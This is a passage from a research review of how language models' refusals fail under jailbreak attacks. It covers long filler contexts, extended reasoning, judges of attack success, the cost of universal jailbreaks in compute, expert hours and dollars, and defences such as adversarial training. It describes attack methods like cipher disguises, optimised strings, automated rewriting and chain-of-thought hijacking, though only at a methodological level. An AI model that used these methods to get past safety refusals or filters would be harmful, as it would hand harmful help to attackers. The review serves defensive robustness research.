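| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Most of the loss of safety came from having to infer the request rather than from the length of the context. The difference between explicit and inferred requests was already 45 percentage points with no unrelated text, and adding 64,000 tokens widened it by only eight. Most models still recognised an explicit request fairly easily when it was buried in a book. The main exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate of safe answers to explicit requests fell from 100 to 55 percent.

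The averages also hide large differences between models. For inferred requests, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 85 percent of the time with no unrelated text and 78 percent with 64,000 tokens of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 81 to 52 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 8 to 22 percent, possibly because the added text made the request harder to piece together.

Fu and colleagues built harmless versions of the same task to check whether the models could still combine the information. GPT-oss-20b worked out the harmless goal 95 to 100 percent of the time, including with 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. At that length, it answered the harmful versions safely 40 to 53 percent of the time. The model could evidently infer the goal but often failed to refuse when the goal was harmful. As with system prompts, refusal depended on how the request was presented as well as on what it asked for.

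### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they lengthen their own context. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, with 100 requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27 percent when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51 percent when it reasoned as usual, and 80 percent when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning, so the increase from 51 to 80 percent may not come from length alone. The model's refusals were also weak to begin with, since it complied with about half of the requests when it reasoned as usual.

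Other models become safer with more reasoning. In tests by Fu and colleagues with 64,000 tokens of unrelated text in the context, raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased safe answers from 12 to 63 percent. The difference may depend on what the model reasons about. A model that has to work out a request's purpose is more likely to notice the harm if it reasons for longer, whereas reasoning about something else mainly adds text between the request and the answer.

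Measurements inside another model, Qwen3-14B, support the second half of this explanation. Zhao and colleagues placed 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning before the answer. Longer reasoning weakened the model's activity along its refusal direction for harmful requests, especially in the later layers, but hardly changed it for harmless ones. It also reduced the model's attention to the harmful words.

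Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations at the last token, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose early and stayed about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker ends the reasoning and the answer begins. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

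When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. They also traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling some of these heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows that changing these components changes the behaviour.

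The meaning of the high plateau is less certain. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could partly be detecting a harmful subject rather than an approaching refusal. In that case, the plateau would show that the model continues to detect the harm as it reasons, and the drop would show that this detection fails to affect the answer. Fine-tuned models with weakened refusals showed a similar pattern. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports that jailbreak text strongly suppressed one group of attention heads in Llama-3-70B, while another group continued to respond to the harm.

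The gradual weakening and the sudden drop may be the same process measured in different ways. Zhao and colleagues measured the signal only at the end of the context, for several lengths of reasoning. If longer reasoning makes the final drop deeper, their measurements would show a steady decline as reasoning lengthens, even if the signal stayed high until just before the end each time. Measuring the signal at every token in the same model, at several reasoning lengths, would show whether this happens.

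### Can accumulated evidence explain this?

In Wolf and colleagues' theory, random words should have no effect, because the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts of the model are about equally likely to produce them. Tiny differences could still add up, since an average bias of 0.0001 per token would shift the log-odds by 20 over 200,000 tokens. But such a bias should push the model in one direction as padding grows, and refusals by GPT-4.1-nano rose and then fell.

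Harmless questions and answers are harder to judge because they still show an assistant that answers everything, which might count as evidence for complying. This could explain some of Kim and colleagues' results, but not those with placeholder Latin. The explanation also conflicts with the multimodal experiments in which harmless demonstrations lowered an attack's success rate.

The effects of system prompts are hard to explain if each part of the context adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as steering and demonstrations do in the belief model. The conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points but left another's unchanged at 16 percent. A fixed addition could produce both results only if, under the second attack, almost every request was far from the threshold between refusal and compliance. Otherwise, the personality must have changed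 how the attack affected the model.

Another possible explanation is diluted attention. Each attention head distributes a fixed total weight over the earlier tokens, so extra text can leave less weight for the words that show a request is harmful. *LongGuard* (2026) measured this in six classifiers that screen text for safety. As harmless filler grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead, attention to it rose, so length alone was not enough to cause the decline.

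Repeating the request also helps agents refuse. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models working with images and text more often failed to refuse as tool output accumulated. Putting the original request back into the context lowered the rate of failed refusals in every model and benchmark tested, by 7.6 percent on average. Dilution therefore seems to be a partial cause of these failures.

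Dilution should weaken any text that is far away or outnumbered, including safety instructions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a safety instruction in the system prompt helped in short contexts but lost its advantage as padding grew, and eventually the model did worse than with no instruction. Dilution can explain why the benefit disappeared, but not why the instruction became a disadvantage. It also cannot explain the effect of a personality prompt a few sentences long, or the 45-point gap for inferred requests in contexts with no filler.

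Those cases fit better with the idea that some inputs are unfamiliar. If refusal training consists mostly of short, explicit requests in a default setting, the model may not have learned to refuse the same requests in other settings. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that one Mistral model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 62.8 to 10.9 percent when an encoder converted the text into a compact numerical form. Filler cannot explain the drop, because compression shortens the context, but the compression may have removed some of the detail that made the requests recognisably harmful.

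Unfamiliarity would also explain why Llama 2 and Llama 3 failed mainly near their maximum input length, and why harmless filler became more dangerous after instruction tuning. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any result would be consistent with it, since an unfamiliar input could make a model refuse more or less. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure how unusual each input was relative to the model's training and use that to predict where refusals would fail.

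Loss of general ability is easier to test, because it should affect harmless tasks too. It explains much of the change in the padded agents, whose scores on harmless and harmful tasks fell together, but not the results for inferred requests, where GPT-oss-20b still solved the harmless versions almost perfectly. Longer contexts also do not always reduce general ability. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents became less successful as tasks required more dependent steps, and that padding the context did not make this decline significantly steeper.

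A single experiment could separate these explanations more cleanly. Researchers would add the same filler to harmful and harmless tasks and, in half of the trials, repeat the request just before the answer. If the repetition restored refusals, dilution would be the likely cause. If the model also failed harmless tasks at the same filler lengths, it would have lost general ability. If refusals stayed weak after the repetition while the model still did well on harmless tasks, unfamiliarity would be the most likely remaining explanation. Recording the log-odds of refusal throughout would also show whether the filler had caused a large shift or the model had been close to complying from the start.

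## Measuring robustness by degree

In most robustness tests, researchers send each harmful request to a model once or a few times, at one prompt strength, and a program marks every answer as harmful or harmless. This produces a single attack success rate. Graded scores, repeated samples and a range of prompt strengths would show much better how close a model is to failing. Some researchers also measure how much computation, money or expert time an attack requires.

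### Judging one answer

The earliest automatic judges searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful jailbreak, so a rambling non-answer could count as harmful. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, instead gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a language model first checks whether the answer is a refusal, and refusals score 0. The model rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are, then combines the ratings into the score.

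This score depends on a model's ability as well as on whether it refuses. A small model that never refuses may score low because it is bad at chemistry. The score therefore indicates risk better than a pass-or-fail verdict does, but it is less accurate about refusal, so a study of how refusal fails should report the refusal check separately from the ratings.

Mu compared StrongREJECT with five other automatic judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The first set has 400 answers, including refusals. The second has 330 harder cases from GPT-4o mini, with no outright refusals, and people labelled only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5 and 93.0 percent. The JailbreakBench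 judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed on 85.5 percent of the second set.

Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge marked about 85 of the 330 harder answers as successes, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its measured success rate would be 26 percent, close to the true 22 percent, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They would not cancel for a more robust model. If only 1 percent of the answers were real successes and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would report about 12 percent, and even JADES would report about 5 percent. Plain refusals are easier to judge than these answers, so the error should be smaller for a model that mostly refuses outright. But as a model becomes more robust, the judge's mistakes may make up a larger share of the reported successes.

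The human labels also follow different rules. Mu counted partly successful answers as successes in the first set, but the second set counts only complete answers. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the second set, lists earlier studies that counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase, was harmful, or broke a company's safety policy. An answer with half of the requested steps could pass or fail depending on the study.

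Huang and colleagues' judge removes irrelevant text from an answer before assessing it. They report 97.27 percent accuracy on their set, but JADES and StrongREJECT both outperformed it on that set in Mu's comparison, which ran all the prompted judges on the same language model. A judge's accuracy evidently depends on the model that runs it as well as on its method. Huang and colleagues also argue that the extra text jailbreaks produce can easily distort StrongREJECT's scores, but StrongREJECT's second place on their own difficult examples counts against that criticism.

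### Do jailbroken models keep their abilities?

A jailbroken model may comply but answer less well than it could, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Success rates miss this loss because they count poor and expert answers alike. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured the jailbreak tax by applying 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and asking them multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

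Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when it reasoned at maximum effort, and it lost 2 percent under the strongest automated attack. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. A pass-or-fail test therefore overstates an attacker's gain more for weak models than for strong ones.

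The loss was larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0 percent on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 percent on average, so the multiple-choice results may understate the loss on long projects. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe, which seems right given how small the loss was under the strongest attack.

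### Repeating one prompt

One sampled answer is an unreliable measure of a prompt, because the next sample may differ. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, drew ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from 20 open models and graded them with the StrongREJECT judge. They recorded the average score, which they call strength, and the best score, which they call success. Three invented prompts show how the two can differ:

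| Prompt | Scores in ten samples | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 five times, 0 five times | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 once, 0 nine times | 0.1 | 1 |

The average score shows how dependably a prompt works, while the best score shows what an attacker willing to retry it many times could get. The best score tends to rise with the number of samples, so a study that reports it also has to report that number. More samples make the average more precise but don't systematically raise it.

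Across 380 pairs of models, a prompt's average score on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. However, the average is a poor substitute for log-odds when success is rare, because all ten samples will usually score zero.

### What one success rate leaves out

Suppose a tester allows 100 attempts at each request, and two invented models both give at least one harmful answer to 40 percent of the requests. Reports based on that test would rank them as equal. At other budgets, they might behave very differently:

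| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 29% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 79% |

Model A fails ten times as often on the first attempt, so it is more dangerous if many casual users each try once, but Model B is more dangerous if a few attackers keep trying.

A report could summarise each curve by its breaking point and its steepness. The breaking point is the number of attempts at which half of the requests have succeeded, about 650 for A and 170 for B. The steepness is also needed because A is not safer at every budget, despite its higher breaking point. B's success rate climbs from 10 to 90 percent over roughly a 300-fold increase in attempts, whereas A's would need an increase of several hundred million times. A's failures are so spread out that a large share of them come at the very start.

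Averages can hide differences between requests, so the report should also give the breaking point for each request, or at least the median and the point by which the first tenth of refusals have failed. It should cover several contexts, because a short system prompt can make a model that looks robust fail often. It should also include the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refuses everything would never reach a breaking point but would be useless.

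One drawback is the amount of testing required. Testing 200 requests at eight prompt strengths in five contexts, with 20 samples for each combination, would require 160,000 answers per attack. A tester can reduce this number by taking fewer samples where the model almost always refuses or almost always complies, and by using log-probabilities where compliance is rare, if the developer provides them. Another drawback is that publishing separate breaking points for each kind of harm could show attackers which safeguards are easiest to override, so developers might share the most detailed results only with regulators and outside testers.

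A curve also needs a horizontal axis, but attacks take different kinds of effort, such as adding demonstrations, making more attempts, or searching at length for a string. To compare attacks, a researcher has to express that effort in a common unit.

### Risk against computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use the number of arithmetic operations as that unit. They estimate that a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, and double that figure when an attack computes gradients, which show how changes in the input would change the output. They also count the operations used by the judge and by any second model that writes the prompts. An attack takes at most ten steps per request, and stops when it succeeds.

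For each number of steps λ, they calculate two quantities:

- *R*(λ), the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded within λ steps.
- *C*(λ), the average number of operations spent per request by then.

Plotting *R* against *C* gives the risk-compute curve. The first summary metric is the computation needed to reach a chosen level of risk, τ:

*C*@τ = the smallest *C*(λ) for which *R*(λ) ≥ τ.

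With τ at 50 percent, this amounts to a breaking point measured in computation. If the attack never reaches τ, the metric is infinite. The second metric, average efficiency, is

AE = (area under the risk-compute curve) / (largest *C* reached).

As defined, this metric is an average risk between 0 and 1. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead report it as risk per trillion operations, with values such as 0.0084, which implies a further division by computation. Where an attack reached 50 percent, most of the reported values are within 15 percent of 0.5/*C*@0.5, so they add little to the first metric. They are more useful where an attack fell short of 50 percent, because they can still rank attacks for which the first metric is infinite.

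The study covered ten open models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The three attacks were an optimised string, repeated rewriting by a second model, and ready-made templates. The table shows how many trillions of operations it took to reach 50 percent risk on HarmBench for nine of the models, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

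| Model | Optimised string | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B before chat training | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After fine-tuning on examples | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
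| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

The first row is the best evidence for the method, because the optimised string took more than six times as much computation as the templates to reach 50 percent, even though all three attacks succeeded on every request. Lower in the table, Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage of chat training and became less robust in the later stages. Success rates alone show most of that decline, so the computation figures mainly add detail there.

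Extra reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3 4B somewhat more robust to templates and much more robust to sustained rewriting, but less robust to optimised strings. Under rewriting, the original model was safer at low budgets and the safety-trained model was safer at higher budgets, a reversal that a test at a single budget would have missed. The budget needed to break the safety-trained model with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment.

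Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that larger models are much better protected against optimised strings, because the compute needed to reach 50 percent rose 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. Most of that increase comes from model size. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so an attack with the same number of steps takes about 15 times as much compute. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 could reflect greater resistance. The drop in the success rate from 99 to 73 percent is better evidence that the larger model resists more. For templates, the compute includes running a judge of fixed size, which partly explains why it rose only 2.8-fold.

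The absolute numbers should also be read with caution. One call to the judge would take about 32 trillion operations by the paper's formula and token counts, which is more than several of the totals in the table. "Not reached" means only that ten steps were not enough, and searches for optimised strings often run for hundreds of steps. The rankings are more dependable because they were very similar on HarmBench and JailbreakBench (rank correlations of at least 0.91).

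The tenth model, Qwen3 8B, stood in for a closed system. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on another model and then tried them on this one, and they succeeded on 15 percent of requests. The success rate soon stopped rising, so a longer search would probably have gained little. The paper names Tulu 3 as the source of the strings in one place and the smallest Qwen2.5 model in another, so it is hard to calculate how much the attacker saves.

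### What computation misses

These experiments needed little computation. A full run of the string attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request. A tenfold increase in that time would not deter anyone with the skill to run the attack. Skill and access are often scarcer than computation. The string search needs a copy of the model's parameters, and an attacker who queries a commercial model thousands of times may lose their account.

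Computation per request also leaves out the work of inventing an attack, which may be large but happens only once. The templates in the study took little computation to run because other people had already found them. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests, that is about 25 seconds of work per request. Once the expert publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

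Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes some of this into account. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The total score places the jailbreak at one of five levels, from informational to critical, and assessors may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This jailbreak would have been severe before the flaw was known. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would score zero for what it adds and fall to the lowest level.

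The scale grades one jailbreak at a time, so it doesn't directly measure how robust a model is. A tester could still use it to improve a robustness curve by plotting the effort needed to find a jailbreak at each level of severity. The curve would distinguish a model that is easy to jailbreak only for minor help from one that is easy to jailbreak even for dangerous help.

### Counting expert hours

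The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of harmful requests. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. These jailbreaks extracted information nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

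For biological misuse, breaking one model took 10 minutes of expert time, and breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Xander Davies of the institute describes the same roughly fortyfold increase in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second. The times apply to the whole system, including any filters around the model, so they are weak evidence about refusal training on its own.

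The figures vary greatly with what the experts attack. Davies gives these approximate times:

| Comparison | Slower to break | Faster to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, two kinds of request | 5 hours for biological misuse | 10 minutes for other harms |
| Recent models from different developers | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

Models with published parameters are usually also quick to break, since anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals and switch off the filters. The second row helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while users post harmful answers on release day, since the company and the users may both be right about different kinds of request.

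Expert time reflects human skill, which computation does not, but it is hard to reproduce because it depends on who the experts are, what they already know and which tools they have. Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. If each figure comes from one successful attempt, the ratio between them is also very uncertain. If success were equally likely at every moment of the work, a measured ratio of 42 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from just above 1 to about 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than this assumption implies. The need for a new attack also suggests that the second model really was harder to break, but two measurements are too few to support a figure as precise as "fortyfold".

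The institute could reduce the uncertainty by giving several experts the same model and plotting the share who have succeeded after each hour. The curve would measure robustness in hours of human effort, and it could include the experts who gave up. Such tests would be expensive, and comparisons between successive models would need to account for experts learning new methods in the meantime.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

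FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, automated a similar test for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and reported the result in dollars. Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four commercial models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal attack.

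| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The gap between $58 and $14,000 is about 240-fold, far too large to come from small differences in testing. The test also used the same attacks and conditions for all four models, so it is a better comparison between companies than the expert hours.

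The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort and already has the toolkit. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The higher prices are estimated minimums for this kind of search. They don't measure the cost of developing a new technique, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks.

The 75 percent cutoff has the same problem as pass-or-fail scoring, because a model would look equally secure whether the best attack reached 70 percent or 5 percent. A better report would give the price of reaching 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent. FAR.AI has already collected several hundred thousand answers, so it may need little new testing to produce one.

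### What developers report

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model. The cards are most useful for comparing a model with its predecessor. For example, OpenAI's published results show that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The results don't show how either model would do with twice as many attempts, or how they compare with a Claude model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same criticism of developers' reports in general.

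Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 instead states that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for the model. This claim is about the worst known outcome, so its weight depends on how hard people looked. Anthropic could write the same sentence after ten hours of unsuccessful searching or after 10,000. If the card also gave the hours spent, the number of testers and the most severe jailbreak they did find, a reader could treat the result as one point on a curve of jailbreak severity against search effort.

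News coverage often reduces robustness to one number for one attack. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by trying again, which depends on whether the classifier misses attempts at random or the same requests every time.

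Another weakness of counting known jailbreaks is that a developer that trains against them will lower the count even if new ones remain just as easy to find. The bug-bounty company 0DIN found that 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it lost access to Fable 5 before it could finish testing. The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that new jailbreaks are harder to find. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

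Any robustness figure for a commercial product reflects the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Tests of Fable and Mythos could therefore give very different results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that queries that triggered Fable 5's safeguards went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who judged only the text of the answer could mistake help from the weaker model for a failure of the stronger one.

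Stricter filters also block more harmless requests. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average at launch. According to the later card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but still triggers its safeguards more often than Opus 5 does. Judging whether Fable 5.1 is a real improvement would require measuring both its resistance to attack and its false alarm rate at the same filter setting, and ideally at several settings.

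Part of the difficulty is that the relevant tests are spread over different chapters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November card, lists separate parts on cybersecurity, general harmlessness, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. These are different risks, so one combined score would be misleading, but developers could run a shared set of attacks at the same budgets for each risk and publish the curves. At present, readers comparing companies must rely on outside tests such as FAR.AI's, which covered only four models. Both of the models that held out have since had successors.

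## What raises the breaking point

A defence can raise the breaking point, so that an attacker needs a stronger prompt to get the same result. It can make the attack success rate rise more slowly as prompts get stronger. It can also cap that rate, however strong the prompt. Many published tests cover only one or two prompt strengths, which is too few to tell these effects apart.

Suppose the log-odds of complying start at −4 and rise by 1 with each unit of prompt strength. One defence lowers the starting value to −8, a second halves the rise per unit, and a third leaves the model unchanged but blocks 80 percent of its harmful answers.

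| Prompt strength | No defence | Lower start | Half the rise | 80% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 20% |

At a strength of 4, lowering the start looks like the best defence, and the other two look about equally good. At 16, only blocking still helps.

When one kind of attack's success rate stops rising in a test, a different kind could still exceed it. For example, the 15 percent limit that Ehghaghi and colleagues found on Qwen3 8B applies only to strings taken from another model. Rewriting the request worked far more often on the smaller Qwen3 4B.

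### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to attack. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and an attack succeeded if an added string turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Using classification let them compare very small models with large ones, but the results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

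Increasing model size alone did not consistently make models more robust. When the task was classifying film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But when the task was detecting spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In the only test of refusal, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the classifiers had not received.

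Davies also describes only a weak link between models' ability and their robustness in a public jailbreaking competition. He credits targeted work, such as separate filters and additional training, for the much larger recent increase in the time experts need to break some models.

In adversarial training, one form of targeted work, a developer attacks a model and then trains it on the results. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attacks' success rates fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation overall, because each round took more.

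In the same study, the log-odds of a successful attack rose smoothly with the logarithm of the attacker's computation, both before and after adversarial training. The rise was often slightly less steep for larger models. For Pythia on the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pre-training computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10 percent of the time after a small amount of it. These results are consistent with a higher breaking point and a somewhat flatter curve, but there is no sign of a ceiling on attack success.

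To compare the two sides' spending, Howe and colleagues held the attack success rate at 2 percent. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker then needs for each example. On logarithmic axes, the relation was roughly a straight line with slope *s*:

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*, with *s* below 1 at every model size studied.

If *s* were 0.5, doubling *D* would multiply *A* by only 1.4, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their computation. With larger models, the whole line moved in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacks could eventually require more computation than defence. They measured both budgets as shares of pre-training computation, which largely cancels out the extra computation needed to run a bigger model, so the shift probably reflects greater resistance to attack.

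The prediction still extrapolates well beyond the largest model in that comparison, which had 6.7 billion parameters. The two compute budgets are also hard to compare directly, because a developer trains a model once, while the attacker in these tests had to use more compute for every example. A slope below 1 shows which side gains from additional compute, but not which side can obtain it.

The protection also depended on where the string appeared. The models had trained on strings at the end of the text. When the string came 90 percent of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

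### Short training strings, longer attacks

Optimising long strings for adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can protect against strings of length *M* by training only on strings whose length is proportional to √*M*. Doubling the training length should then protect against attacks four times as long.

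They proved this for a much simpler system than a chat model. It has a single layer of linear attention, and it predicts a number from *N* worked examples in its prompt. The attacker adds further examples at the end and can alter each one by a limited amount. After adversarial training on *M*_train altered examples, the error caused by *M*_test of them has an upper bound that includes the term

*N*² × *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴.

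The bound stays the same if *M*_train grows in proportion to the square root of *M*_test. The fourth power arises because training reduces the system's sensitivity to its prompt roughly in proportion to *M*_train², and the error depends on the square of that sensitivity. However, training also makes the system less sensitive to honest examples, so in this theory some of the robustness comes from ignoring useful information.

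The theory gives a proportion, so we cannot use it to calculate how many tokens are enough for a real model. One testable prediction is that a model trained on 20-token strings should resist 120-token attacks about as well as a model trained on 5-token strings resists attacks of 7 or 8 tokens.

The researchers trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on attack strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack used the same search method as the training, its success rate correlated with √*M*_test/*M*_train, where *M*_test is the length of the strings used in the attack and *M*_train is the length of those used in training. The correlation was above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20-token strings reduced the attack's success by at least 30 percent in every setting, even against 120-token strings. This training took 12 to 14 hours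 per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

The correlation is stronger evidence for the general claim than for the square root, because it would also be positive if attacks worked better with longer strings and worse after training on longer ones. With four other search methods, the correlation was inconsistent, and on Llama-3-8B it was not statistically significant for any of them. For two of these methods, Fu, Ding and colleagues explain that training had already reduced attack success to nearly zero in most cases, which left little variation.

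The limits of this training were clearest against attacks that reword the request. Automated rewriting succeeded on 84 percent of requests to Vicuna-7B before training and on 42 to 55 percent afterwards, and training on longer strings brought no consistent benefit. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 71 percent to between 17 and 26 percent. A template that wraps the request in a fictional scene stopped working on both models after training on 20-token strings, so the training also gives some protection against attacks that don't use such strings.

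Safety training on attacks in ordinary language can also fail to protect a model against optimised strings. Such training left Qwen3 4B less resistant to these strings, and Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that they often lie outside the model's training data. A developer may therefore need to train on both kinds of attack.

Fu, Ding and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts, and their theory does not readily extend to them because it assumes that the attacker's addition is not much longer than the original prompt. A many-shot prompt can add tens of thousands of tokens to a one-line question. Training on many-shot attacks has flattened the curve in a small model, but only for prompts no longer than those in training.

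### More time to reason

A reasoning model can spend more computation on a request without further training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this as a defence on o1-preview and o1-mini. In the clearest experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers, sometimes hundreds of them. Longer attacks worked better, but extra reasoning raised the breaking point, since the success rate of an attack of any fixed length tended towards zero as the model reasoned more.

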